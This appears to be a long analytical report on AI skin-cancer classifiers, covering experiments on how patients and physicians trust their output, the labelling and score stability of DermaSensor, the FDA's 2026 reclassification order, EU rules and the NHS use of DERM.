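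Rerouting seems the best choice for the skin clinic, because its main drawback is the specialist time it takes, whereas the other two designs risk missing melanomas. This judgement rests more on reasoning than on experiments, since Farzaneh and colleagues simulated rerouting with stored answers and neither Jabbour's experiment nor Bondi's included it. A good trial would randomly assign flagged photographs to the three designs and count how many melanomas were treated late under each.

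How much specialist time rerouting takes depends on the detector. To catch 15 of the 20 unfamiliar photographs instead of 9, the example detector would have to reroute 211 photographs per 1,000 instead of 58. If dermatologists fall behind, rerouted patients could wait longer than those with an ordinary positive result. The system could set an earlier review deadline when the hidden score is high, but physicians who learned of this rule might infer from a routine deadline that the score was low.

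Withholding a prediction may also affect how the dermatologist responds. In the respiratory experiment, missed treatments rose by 11 points among physicians and 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, so longer training did not obviously protect against the effect. The dermatologist should therefore get a direct request to assess the lesion from scratch, along with the reason for the flag.

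Rerouting flagged cases won't by itself make the tool equally safe for all skin tones. The Stanford AI Lab describes theoretical results suggesting that withholding predictions is rarely a good way to remove differences in accuracy between groups. A tool that makes confident errors on dark skin will keep showing them, so the clinic still needs the fixed rule that sends photographs of patients with dark skin to a dermatologist.

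## Experiments with patients and the public

Patients usually lack the medical training to check a result page, and they may read it alone at home. Researchers have tested several features that might help them judge it: a warning that the model can fail, an explanation of the diagnosis, a list of possible conditions and a promise that a dermatologist supervises the tool.

### Telling people that the model can be wrong

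In October 2025, Ventura and colleagues showed 418 UK adults 15 skin lesions each. Each photograph appeared beside a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a reliability score on the same scale (based on how closely the image matched the training data) and a heat map of the areas that had most influenced the prediction. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction and how trustworthy it was, and estimated its accuracy. The 10% with the best accuracy estimates received a £1.50 bonus.

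The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five introductions. The table gives the average of the two trust ratings, out of 100.

| Introduction | Average trust |
|---|---|
| No example predictions | 67 |
| Two confident predictions | 70 |
| Two unconfident predictions | 71 |
| One confident and one unconfident prediction | 71 |
| One of each, plus a warning that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can greatly change the output | 73 |

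The only statistically significant difference was between the first and last groups. The last group, which was told about a weakness, trusted the predictions six points more than the first and estimated their accuracy to be about six points higher. Perhaps developers who admit a weakness seem more honest, but the last group had also seen example predictions, and the first hadn't. The last two groups differed only in the warning, and the two-point gap between them could easily be due to chance. People in the last group do seem to have noticed the warning, because their answers to a check after the introduction differed clearly from those of the other groups.

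More trust isn't necessarily worse, because it can bring people's ratings closer to the classifier's actual performance. Ventura and colleagues also measured how far each person's ratings were from six benchmarks of that performance, such as the classifier's accuracy on the 15 cases that person saw. This distance differed significantly between the first and last groups on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four for estimated accuracy. The two groups' scores on a 30-question trust scale at the end didn't differ after the researchers adjusted for people's general tendency to trust AI and a few other characteristics. Such inconsistent results would be expected if the warning simply raised ratings a little, since a rise from 67 to 73 brings people closer to a benchmark of 80 but further from one of 60.

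### How much the cases mattered

The researchers had sorted the photographs into five sets of 15, and the classifier did better on some sets than on others. Which set people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their case-by-case trust matched the benchmarks, and the introduction explained about another 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people's experience of a tool matters more than what they learn about it beforehand.

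The 31% probably overstates the effect of experience. Suppose everyone gives a trust rating of 70 whatever they see, and three groups see sets on which the classifier is right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time. The first group trusts it 10 points too much, the second trusts it the right amount, and the third trusts it 10 points too little. The choice of set then explains all the variation in calibration, although nobody reacted to the cases. The set explained only 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introduction added 5%.

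The researchers also didn't tell participants which predictions were wrong, so participants could judge the classifier only by how convincing its output looked. This may be why their trust didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases. The physicians in Groh and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, saw the correct diagnosis after each image and relied more on the better classifier. A patient with one worrying spot gets no such practice, so a result page for patients can't depend on it.

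The study had no comparison group without the reliability score. The paper also doesn't report whether people trusted a prediction less when its reliability score was low, which would be the most useful result for anyone designing an uncertainty flag. Another team could work this out from the public data. They would have to treat the three ratings as one, because the correlations between them were 0.87 to 0.93, apparently because most people formed a single overall impression of each prediction.

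Participants in the study did not have to decide whether to see a doctor. A patient whose trust in a "low risk" result drops from 75 to 65 may still stay at home. The warning concerned small changes to photographs, and no group was told that a classifier misses more melanomas on dark skin. Telling dark-skinned patients this might make them more careful about a reassuring result, or it might deter some of them from using the service. Researchers should test such a warning with dark-skinned patients.

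### Explanations that persuade

A larger experiment measured people's diagnoses as well as their opinions. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The detailed figures here come from the December 2025 preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study under a new title in August 2026, and *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead author's department at Columbia University (Columbia DBMI), gives the same main results for that version.

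Each person judged 12 photographs. Half showed melanomas, and half showed brown or black skin (phototypes V–VI). The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier got ten right and two wrong. They randomly assigned each person to one of four displays and to seeing the classifier's answer either before or after giving their own. The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, when people who had first answered alone saw the classifier's answer.

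| Display | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Explanation by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The language model's explanations raised people's accuracy most when the classifier was right and lowered it most when the classifier was wrong. They had the best overall result only because the classifier was right five times as often as it was wrong. There is moderate evidence that the explanations were more persuasive than the basic display. The change in accuracy when the classifier was right differed from the change when it was wrong by 34.5 points with explanations and 23.2 points with the basic display, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). But neither the larger gain nor the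 larger loss with explanations was significant on its own, and each person saw only two wrong predictions.

The explanations came from GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model. The researchers gave it the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis, and instructed it to list only reasons for that diagnosis. It therefore generated supporting reasons even when the diagnosis was wrong. In one case, the classifier had labelled an unusual but benign mole as a melanoma. The explanation cited the mole's mismatched halves, which are a warning sign for melanoma but also occur in benign moles of this kind. A lay reader could check that the halves were different and conclude that the diagnosis was right.

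Three dermatologists had rated the quality of the explanations, heat maps and similar images. When the classifier was right, even poor explanations improved people's accuracy by 9 to 11 points more than poor heat maps or poor similar images did. This suggests that fluent text persuades people whether or not its content is good. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have made the text sound more confident. Explanations that gave the evidence on both sides or reported low confidence might do less harm, but the experiment didn't include any.

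The study also can't show whether a confidence figure protects people from errors. The basic display included one, but it is unclear from the preprint whether the other three did. In an MIT news office article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe also mentions a confidence level only for the basic display. If the others lacked one, the basic display may have done less harm because it showed the classifier's confidence or because it had no persuasive text.

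With the classifier's help, accuracy rose by 11 points on harmless moles but by only half a point on melanomas, and that half-point gain could easily be due to chance. People raised fewer false alarms but did not find noticeably more cancers. Fewer false alarms are a benefit, but a developer who advertised "improved accuracy" based on the average gain would mislead most readers.

### When the classifier is worse on dark skin

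The table implies that people benefit from a classifier only if it is right often enough. If the gains and losses stay the same at other levels of accuracy, the average change with a language model's explanation is

change = 13.4 × share of predictions that are right − 21.1 × share that are wrong

The break-even point comes when the classifier is right about 61% of the time, or 63% with the basic display. Below these levels, people would do better without help.

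Suppose the classifier in the running example is right about 85% of lesions on light skin and 55% of those on dark skin. Both displays would lower lay people's accuracy on dark skin by about 2 points. On light skin, the basic display would raise it by about 5 points and the language model's explanation by about 8. The explanation, which is more persuasive, would therefore widen the accuracy gap between light and dark skin by about 10 points, compared with about 7 for the basic display. This assumes that people respond to advice the same way for all skin tones, which may not be true.

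Xu and colleagues trained their classifier to perform about equally well on light and dark skin. When lay people used it, the gap between their accuracy on light skin and on dark skin fell from 3.2 points to 1.7. Among physicians, the gap fell from 4.6 points to 2.9. Neither change was statistically significant, so the study provides only weak evidence that such a classifier narrows the gap in its users' accuracy.

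Xu and colleagues suggest that the gap widened among primary care physicians in Groh and colleagues' experiment because one of the two classifiers used was much less accurate. This is plausible, and if it is right, developers can't assume that AI help will always reduce inequality.

### The same displays with physicians

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, but on a much harder task. The physicians typed up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. Most showed eczema, Lyme disease, a common rash called pityriasis rosea, or a skin lymphoma. The classifier was right about 79% of the time.

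Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases. With help, this rose to 33%, and the share of cases with a correct answer among their three diagnoses rose from 16% to 60%. The accuracy of the first diagnosis rose by 26 percentage points with the basic display, 22 with heat maps, 21 with similar images and 18 with a language model's explanation. The order was the reverse for lay people. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with no explanation, but the difference between the basic display and the language model's explanation wasn't statistically significant. Judging by the preprint's statistics, only about 25 physicians gave their own answer before seeing the language model's explanation.

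When the classifier was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by no more than about 2 percentage points, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that physicians resist bad advice. However, the physicians started at only 11.5% accuracy, so they had few correct answers to lose, while the lay people started at about 70%. A physician who replaces a wrong diagnosis with the classifier's wrong diagnosis has also followed bad advice, but this doesn't change the accuracy figure. The results would be more convincing if the paper reported how often physicians adopted the classifier's wrong diagnoses.

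The researchers gave 320 medical students the same task as the physicians, which removes the difference in difficulty. They labelled a participant "deferential" if that person was never right about an image that the classifier got wrong. After the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, the share of deferential people was 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. This is some evidence that medical experience helps people catch the classifier's errors. But the label would also fit students who ignored the classifier and didn't know the diagnosis.

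Lay people labelled deferential had been less accurate than the others before they saw any advice (66%, compared with 73%). Xu and colleagues infer that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. They may well be right, but part of the link comes from how the study defined deference. People who are bad at recognising melanomas are more likely to get the two critical photographs wrong, whether or not they defer to the classifier.

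The language model's explanations may have helped physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. With the explanations, more confident physicians tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49), whereas without AI help there was almost no such relationship (0.08). Among lay people, the explanations made confidence a poorer guide to accuracy when the classifier was wrong. A text written for dermatologists may therefore be unsuitable for patients.

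### Seeing the AI's answer first

Some participants gave their own answer before they saw the classifier's. The others saw the classifier's answer first, then reconsidered their diagnosis after the researchers hid that answer. The final accuracy of the two groups was almost the same. It differed by half a point among lay people and 2 points among physicians, and neither difference was significant.

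Seeing the classifier's answer first may still make people defer more. When it came first, the share of deferential people was about 8 percentage points higher among lay people and 19 points higher among physicians who saw a language model's explanation. Columbia DBMI describes the clinicians as noticeably more likely to defer in this case, but in the preprint neither difference was statistically significant after adjustment for other characteristics.

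Asking for the user's view first takes little effort, so it seems worth doing even on this evidence. Patients can't reasonably diagnose their own moles, but before showing a result the page could ask how long the spot has been there and whether it has grown, itched or bled. A patient who has just typed "it has doubled in size since March" may be less easily reassured by a low score, and the dermatologist needs that information anyway.

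### Knowing the name but not the next step

A patient can learn the right name for a skin condition and still not know whether to see a doctor. Rory Sayres of Google and colleagues tested this in *Consumer Understanding of Skin Concerns With an AI-Powered Informational Tool* (*JAMA Dermatology*, 2026) with 2,345 people in the United States who had looked for information about a skin concern in the previous year. According to Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026), participants saw photographs and histories of other patients and reported what they thought the condition was and what the patient should do next. The researchers randomly assigned them to use ordinary web tools, a prototype app that showed its own predictions, or the same app showing lists of possible diagnoses that dermatologists had prepared.

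People who used the AI were more accurate and more confident about the condition. Reports disagree about whether they also chose better next steps. Practical Dermatology calls the improvement modest, while Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports none. Google Research's *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* appears to show that 30% chose correctly with the AI and 27% without it, a difference small enough to fit either description. If so, about seven in ten people who used the AI still chose the wrong next step.

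AMJ's *AI Skin Conditions Tool Improves Recognition* reports that the group that saw dermatologists' lists instead of the AI's predictions still had trouble interpreting the information. This suggests that the AI's errors were not the main problem, so a more accurate classifier is unlikely to be enough. The man with the spot on his forearm, for example, could understand a 20% chance of melanoma and still not know that it calls for an urgent appointment. If the page tells him to attend the appointment, he does not have to judge this himself.

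These participants judged other people's skin. In a related study, *Navigating Skin Concerns with AI*, 110 people in a diverse, multilingual community used an app for their own skin concerns and also talked to clinicians in person. They became better at naming their condition, but the study reported no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. They relied heavily on finding an example image that looked like their own skin.

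That habit is risky if most of the examples show light skin. The woman with the dark patch on her sole might find no melanoma that resembles her patch and decide that it must be something else. Xu and colleagues' similar-image display reduced this problem by showing two examples with the same skin tone as the photograph and one with a different tone. A developer copying this needs enough images of confirmed melanomas on dark skin to choose from.

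### Telling patients that a dermatologist is involved

Telling patients about the specialist review would probably make them more willing to follow the advice. In *Effect Of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust*, Swain, Masic and colleagues (2026) tested this with 879 Dutch adults from a hospital's patient panel. The participants' average age was 62.5, and 21% had already had skin cancer, so they probably resembled a skin clinic's patients more closely than most online volunteers do.

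Each person imagined using a skin cancer app in four scenarios. The advice came from AI alone or from AI with a remote dermatologist, and the app rated the risk as high or low. Average trust was 65.7 out of 100 for AI alone and 76.9 with a dermatologist. The odds that people intended to follow the advice were 1.7 times as high with a dermatologist (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.22). For example, if 70% of patients intended to follow advice from AI alone, about 80% would intend to follow it with a dermatologist involved.

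People were also more willing to follow high-risk advice than low-risk advice, with odds 2.9 times as high. The researchers had asked half of them to imagine being worried about a spot and the other half to imagine being merely curious. A high-risk rating had a stronger effect on the worried group. Some people evidently hesitate to accept a reassuring result. This caution could protect them when the tool misses a cancer, but it also leads to unnecessary appointments.

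The trial measured what people said they would do about an imaginary spot, and real patients may behave differently. Swain and colleagues also conclude that supervision increased willingness to follow the advice entirely by increasing trust. Their evidence for this is weaker than for the overall effect, because they randomly varied supervision but not trust. Some people may have rated their trust higher because they had already decided to follow the advice.

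The scenarios didn't involve real diagnoses, so the trial can't show whether a dermatologist's involvement makes people more likely to accept a mistake. If a patient's page says "Low risk. Supervised by a dermatologist" before the dermatologist has seen the photographs, the patient may trust the result as if it had been checked and ignore a spot that keeps growing. The page should instead say that a dermatologist hasn't yet assessed the photographs, give the date by which one will, and tell the patient what to do if the spot changes before then.

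## Labels, rules and routine use of authorised devices

Makers of authorised devices have had to decide what to show on the screen and what to disclose on the label. The best-documented case is DermaSensor, a handheld device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in January 2024 for primary care physicians and other doctors who aren't dermatologists. Hospitals in England use DERM, which analyses photographs and can discharge patients without a dermatologist seeing the case.

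### DermaSensor's instructions and scores

DermaSensor uses pulses of white light rather than photographs. The physician touches a probe to the lesion, and the device measures the light that returns from the skin at 47 wavelengths. An algorithm compares the pattern with patterns from lesions whose diagnosis is known. The screen then shows "Investigate Further" for a positive result or "Monitor" for a negative one. According to The Hospitalist, the first suggests a referral to a dermatologist and the second suggests no immediate need for one. A positive result also comes with a similarity score from 1 to 10. A higher score means the pattern looks more like those from cancers.

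The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *DermaSensor* reproduces, describes the main trial. Thirty primary care physicians in the United States and Australia scanned 1,579 suspicious lesions on 1,005 patients, without seeing the device's results, and biopsied every lesion. There were 224 cancers, including 19 highly atypical moles that the trial counted as melanomas. The device gave a positive result for 214 of the 224, a sensitivity of 95.5%, but its specificity was only 20.7%. The physicians' own assessments had a sensitivity of 83.0% and a specificity of 54.2%.

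The first row of the table follows from those totals, and the other rows come from the FDA's summary.

| Result | Lesions | Cancers | Share that were cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 291 | 10 | 3.4% |
| Investigate Further, 1 | 202 | 13 | 6.4% |
| Investigate Further, 2 | 213 | 7 | 3.3% |
| Investigate Further, 3 | 177 | 15 | 8.5% |
| Investigate Further, 4 | 132 | 14 | 10.6% |
| Investigate Further, 5 | 103 | 12 | 11.7% |
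| Investigate Further, 6 | 104 | 25 | 24.0% |
| Investigate Further, 7 | 117 | 33 | 28.2% |
| Investigate Further, 8 | 101 | 26 | 25.7% |
| Investigate Further, 9 | 77 | 31 | 40.3% |
| Investigate Further, 10 | 62 | 38 | 61.3% |

In the trial, 3% of lesions that scored 2 out of 10 were cancerous, as were 26% of those that scored 8. A physician could easily read those scores as a 20% and an 80% chance of cancer. The score measures resemblance to cancer, and a lesion can resemble a cancer and still probably be benign, because benign lesions are much more common. Lesions that scored 1 were cancerous more often than those that scored 2, though chance could explain that.

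The share of lesions at each score that were malignant also depends on the base rate, which was 14% in the trial. If only 6% of lesions were malignant, as in urgent UK referrals, the usual correction for base rate would lower the share for a score of 10 from 61% to about 38%. The FDA therefore presents the table as evidence that higher scores go with more cancer, not as a forecast of how often lesions with a given score will be malignant in another clinic.

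The company describes the score less carefully. In a brochure, DermaSensor (2024) put it under the heading "Objective, Probabilistic Output". The heading in DermaSensor's *Clinical Compendium 2025* (2025) is "Objective, Quantitative Output", which is an improvement, but the company still promises physicians and patients a "quantitative cancer risk result". A physician who has read that phrase could reasonably take a score of 7 to mean a 70% risk of cancer.

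### One risk, two instructions

A "Monitor" result is useful because it lowered the chance of cancer from 14% to 3.4%. But lesions with a score of 2 had almost the same risk, and the device gave the opposite instruction for them. The 95% confidence intervals are about 2% to 6% for "Monitor" and 1.5% to 7% for a score of 2. Even when scores of 1 and 2 are combined, 4.8% of the lesions were cancer, which doesn't differ significantly from 3.4%. More than a quarter of all lesions in the trial had a score of 1 or 2.

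Any threshold puts some similar lesions on opposite sides. If the company had counted scores of 1 and 2 as "Monitor", the device would have referred 395 fewer benign lesions but missed 20 more cancers. Its sensitivity would have dropped to 87% and specificity would have risen to 50%, which is close to what the physicians achieved without it. Referring about 20 benign lesions to find one more cancer is a reasonable choice for a device meant to catch what physicians miss.

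"Monitor" sounds reassuring and "Investigate Further" sounds like a warning, and a physician who sees only these labels can't tell that the risks may be equal. Melanoma, one of the more dangerous skin cancers, made up 29 of the 224 cancers in the trial but 5 of the 10 that the device missed by labelling them "Monitor". The other five were a highly atypical mole, two squamous cell carcinomas and two basal cell carcinomas.

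Physicians act on the reassurance. In one of the FDA's reader studies, 77 primary care physicians decided whether to refer patients with mostly pigmented lesions, then saw the device's output and could revise their decisions. They changed 248 decisions about cancers from "don't refer" to "refer", and 49 from "refer" to "don't refer". The FDA fairly counts this as a benefit of five to one. But those 49 referrals were correct, and a sentence giving the risk next to the word "Monitor" might have prevented some of these reversals.

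In another reader study, 108 physicians used the device on 50 lesions, half of them malignant. The share of cancers they referred rose from 82.0% to 91.4%, while the share of benign lesions they did not refer fell from 44.2% to 32.4%. The compendium describes the second change as non-significant but gives a p-value of 0.026, which would normally count as significant.

### A second scan

The score would be hard to interpret even with the right percentage beside it, because it often changes when someone scans the same lesion again. In the company's test, at least two physicians scanned each of 64 lesions four times, twice with each of two devices. For every score from 1 to 8, the next scan gave the same score less than 37.5% of the time. Agreement was 50% for a score of 9 and 62.5% for 10.

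If one scan gave the positive result, "Investigate Further", the other agreed 95% of the time, but if one gave "Monitor", the other agreed only 46% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 60%). A second scan is therefore more likely to contradict "Monitor", the result that can keep a patient from seeing a dermatologist.

Most of this instability seems to affect benign lesions. For high-risk lesions, repeated scans agreed 97% of the time. The FDA found the results acceptable alongside the device's high sensitivity and had the company include them in the labelling. A physician still needs a rule for what to do when two scans disagree, because someone who keeps scanning until "Monitor" appears will miss more cancers than expected from the trial. The safest rule is to treat a lesion as positive if any scan is positive.

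The compendium's table groups the scores into three bands, with a cancer risk of 6% for scores of 1–3, 18% for 4–7 and 40% for 8–10. Broad bands suit such an unstable score better than ten separate steps. But the table appears to swap the shares of lesions in the lower two bands, giving 29% for the lowest and 37% for the middle, whereas the FDA's counts give 37% and 29%. A reader would conclude that the device gives low positive scores less often than it does.

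### How much the device flags elsewhere

Results outside the main trial vary considerably. The compendium summarises a study at the University of Pittsburgh in which 150 patients each chose a lesion that worried them. The device gave "Investigate Further" for 138 lesions and "Monitor" for 12. None of the 12 was cancer, so the compendium reports a negative predictive value of 100%. But 12 lesions are too few to establish that a "Monitor" result is safe, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 100%.

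A device that flags 92% of lesions also gives a physician little help in deciding whom to refer. Its specificity was 9% in that study, compared with 61% in an earlier study of lesions that patients had chosen at a primary care site. The label restricts the device to lesions that a physician already finds suspicious. Neither study followed that rule, so both are better evidence about misuse than about normal use. A clinic that let patients pick the lesions couldn't use either study to predict how many referrals it would make.

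The melanoma sensitivity of 90–96% advertised in the compendium also needs careful reading. In the main trial, the device found 24 of 29 melanomas (83%). Adding the highly atypical moles raises this to 42 of 48 (88%), and then excluding patients under 40, for whom the device isn't intended, raises it to 37 of 41 (90%). Each step is defensible, but a physician who reads "90%" would assume it refers to melanomas alone.

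### The warning about darker skin

On DermaSensor's label, the company states that "less data is available" on how well the device detects melanoma in patients with phototypes IV–VI, and connects this with the lower prevalence of skin cancer among them. The company advises physicians to base referrals for suspicious pigmented lesions in this group mainly on clinical concern. The table gives the data behind the warning.

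| Phototype | Melanomas and highly atypical moles detected | Training samples |
|---|---|---|
| I | 10 of 10 | 67 |
| II | 11 of 12 | 332 |
| III | 11 of 14 | 244 |
| IV | 4 of 5 | 46 |
| V | 5 of 6 | 8 |
| VI | 1 of 1 | 3 |
| Not recorded | – | 367 |

The device detected 10 of 12 of these lesions on skin types IV–VI (83%, 95% confidence interval about 55% to 95%) and 32 of 36 on types I–III (89%, about 75% to 96%). These figures are compatible with a device that works equally well on everyone, but also with one that misses 10% of melanomas on light skin and 40% on dark skin. Only 11 of the training samples are known to have come from types V and VI. A second set, which the developers used for tuning, had 70 samples from these types but only 38 melanomas and highly atypical moles across all skin types.

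Even these numbers overstate how many people with dark skin took part. The trial had 128 participants with types V and VI, but 976 of its 1,005 participants identified as white, so at least 99 of the 128 must have been white. Only seven people in the trial identified as Black or African American. A white person who tans easily and very rarely burns counts as type V, so a physician can learn very little about brown or black skin from "Phototypes IV–VI" on this label.

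Low prevalence also only partly explains the shortage. The company excluded lesions on the palms and soles and under the nails, which account for a larger share of melanomas in dark-skinned people than in light-skinned people. The FDA acknowledges in its summary that this exclusion contributed to the mix of participants, but the label sentence mentions only prevalence. The woman with the dark patch on her sole would fall outside the device's tested use both because of the patch's location and because the trial included so few patients like her.

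The wording doesn't convey any of this. "Less data" could mean 1,200 melanomas instead of 5,000, and a physician would have no reason to suspect that the company had tested the device on only one lesion of this kind on type VI skin. The advice in the second sentence is much better, because it tells the physician what to do, but it is easy to overlook. In the compendium's list of precautions, it comes just before a reminder to keep the handheld unit in its base, and the same list includes advice on floor materials.

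Before authorisation, the company ran a simulated-use test with 30 physicians, nurses and other staff, and the FDA reviewed it. All 30 identified what the device is for and knew that it can't diagnose cancer by itself. The summary doesn't report whether they understood the similarity score or the advice on darker skin.

The FDA compared the device with physicians on the same 12 lesions. The physicians caught 8 and the device caught 10, which the FDA took to suggest a margin of safety, but a difference of two lesions is weak support for that. In the reader study of mostly pigmented lesions, physicians' sensitivity for melanoma on type IV skin fell from 73% to 58% after they saw the device's output, while it rose for types I, II, III and V. The study included only two lesions on type IV skin, so the fall may be due to chance, but it is the only direct evidence on how the output affects physicians'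 decisions about melanoma in those patients.

Elsewhere in the compendium, the company claims that "skin color has not been found to impact DermaSensor results". It cites the sensitivity for all cancers, which was 96.5% for skin types I–III and 92.2% for types IV–VI (95% confidence interval 82.1% to 96.8%). The difference isn't statistically significant, but the interval is consistent with a gap of 14 points. Basal and squamous cell carcinomas also made up 176 of the 224 cancers in the trial, so the overall sensitivity mostly reflects how well the device detects them. A physician who reads this page first will probably give little weight to the warning about melanoma.

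### The follow-up study

When the FDA authorised the device, it required the company to do further testing in groups that had few melanomas in the original studies. Clinical Trials Finder's *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study*, a copy of the registry entry, describes a study of 396 people aged 40 or over with lesions suspicious for melanoma. The study began in October 2024. A second copy, Biotech Hunter's *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study*, lists two recruiting sites, in Morehead City and New Smyrna Beach, and gives April 2027 as the expected end of the main data collection. Neither copy includes results.

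The study may do little to fill the gap. People of any ethnic group can join, but the entry sets no minimum number with dark skin, and it again excludes palms, soles and nails. Of the 961 lesions from the main trial that the FDA used to assess melanoma performance, 12 were melanomas or highly atypical moles on skin types IV–VI. At that rate, 396 lesions would include about five, far short of the 59 needed to rule out a miss rate of 5% or more. The company could get closer to 59 by deliberately recruiting dark-skinned patients, which the entry doesn't prohibit.

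Outsiders also cannot easily check progress. The FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Database* lists studies that the agency has ordered under one part of US law and marks any that are delayed. In June 2026 it had 21 active orders, none for DermaSensor, possibly because the FDA attached this requirement to the authorisation itself. Physicians have used the device since 2024 with a label that gives no date for better data.

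### The FDA's 2026 order

In March 2026, the FDA published a broader set of requirements in *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The order, which took effect on 24 April, covers software-aided devices that dermatologists and other physicians trained in skin cancer use on lesions they already find suspicious. DermaSensor falls under a separate regulation because its users lack that training. The order moves the devices it covers from the FDA's strictest class to the middle one, so a maker can now gain clearance by showing that its device is as safe and effective as one already on the market.

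In return, the maker must show that physicians are more accurate with the device than without it. The device on its own must detect at least 90% of lesions with a high potential to spread, or the maker must give a clinical reason for accepting less. The maker must also justify the device's specificity, but there is no required minimum. Tests must cover patients of different ages and skin phototypes and lesions on different body sites, with a separate analysis for each relevant group.

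The label must then include

- sensitivity, specificity and confidence intervals, with results for all clinically relevant subgroups;
- the patient population that developers used to train the algorithm;
- groups for whom the device may work less well or hasn't been validated;
- what each output means, and the risks of misreading it.

The last item would require a maker to address the confusion between a similarity score and a probability. But the maker could do so in a booklet, because the FDA doesn't require any of this information on the result screen.

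The 90% minimum applies to the device's overall sensitivity, not to each group. A device that finds 190 of 200 melanomas on light skin and 8 of 10 on dark skin would pass, with an overall sensitivity of 94%. The maker would have to publish the 8 of 10, but the FDA sets no minimum number of melanomas per group. With so few, the maker could add that the difference isn't statistically significant. One commenter proposed that the confidence interval must lie above 90%, but the order doesn't specify whether it must. DermaSensor's 37 of 41 would just pass on the percentage alone, but its confidence interval goes down to 77%.

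A minimum for sensitivity alone can encourage makers to build devices that flag almost everything. The FDA based the order on two earlier devices, MelaFind and Nevisense. Dermatology Times' *AI-Enabled Devices Equip PCPs to Provide Specialty Care* reports that MelaFind left the market after its specificity of 10% led to unnecessary biopsies. Nevisense, which is still on sale, has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 34% for melanoma. The requirement that physicians become more accurate should prevent the worst cases, although the maker can choose how to measure accuracy.

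In July 2022, most members of the FDA's outside advisory panel did not think enough was known to write adequate conditions, and they wanted more evidence on how the devices perform in real use. Some opposed moving the devices to a lower class at all. The FDA answered that it had enough information from MelaFind's application, published research and its databases of adverse events and recalls. But it adopted several of the panel's suggestions, including the 90% minimum and the disclosure of the training population.

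The FDA also added a requirement for studies after clearance, but it can waive them if it finds the earlier data sufficient. The possible waiver matters most for dark skin. According to the FDA's summary of the meeting, the panel unanimously wanted all skin types included. It was willing to let a maker sell a device before the data on darker skin were complete, but worried that companies would then lose the motivation to collect them. The DermaSensor study suggests that this worry was justified, since it had two sites and no recruitment target for dark skin.

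Patients can't yet use such a device on their own in the United States. In the order, the FDA states that it has not authorised any phone or web application that gives lay people diagnostic information about skin lesions.

### European rules

The EU's AI Act sets similar disclosure duties for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Article 13 requires the maker to tell users the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could endanger health, and to help them interpret its output. Article 14 adds that the people overseeing the system must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the FDA's order covers only indirectly, as overreliance on the device.

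The EU's AI Act requires a maker to report performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", whereas the FDA requires it for every clinically relevant subgroup. The Act sets no minimum sensitivity for skin cancer, because it covers AI of all kinds. The original text applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest, so a maker needs to check which date is in force.

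### DERM in the NHS

DERM, made by the UK company Skin Analytics, is closer to the classifier in the running example. Staff photograph the lesion through a dermoscopic lens on a smartphone, and the program returns one of seven labels: melanoma, three other cancers or pre-cancers of the skin's surface (which NICE lists as squamous cell carcinoma, intra-epidermal carcinoma and actinic keratosis), basal cell carcinoma, atypical mole or benign. If a lesion has features of more than one type, DERM gives it the more serious label. A dermatologist then looks at the photographs of every lesion with a cancer or pre-cancer label.

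When a hospital uses DERM autonomously, a patient whose lesion is labelled "benign" leaves the urgent pathway without a dermatologist's review. NHS England expects this to happen in about 30% of cases. It counted more than 650,000 urgent referrals in 2023/24. If DERM could assess everyone referred, about 195,000 people a year would leave the pathway this way, and if 0.1% of them had a missed cancer, that would be 195 people. The real numbers would be smaller, because many lesions fall outside what DERM is allowed to assess.

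NICE has become more willing to let the NHS use DERM. In its draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), NICE wanted more research before the NHS used the tool. The final guidance of May 2025 allows its use for three years while hospitals and the company collect evidence. NICE judged that DERM may detect cancer about as accurately as a dermatologist, but it was unclear whether the tool would free up dermatologists' time.

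NHS England suggests that a hospital start with a clinician checking DERM's results and move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". According to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, this clarification dates from December 2025. The clarification doesn't define confidence. A hospital might reasonably feel confident after 500 benign results without a known miss. But if one in 200 benign results were actually a cancer, a hospital whose clinicians caught every cancer would still have an 8% chance of finding none in 500.

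The rule for patients with black or brown skin is stricter. NHS England wants a clinician to review their cases for the whole three years, although it says DERM performs about as well for them as for other patients. NICE rates the existing data on these patients as "limited evidence" and requests more in its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2026). The two positions are compatible because few of the cases so far come from these patients. Keeping the review until larger studies are available is the right response.

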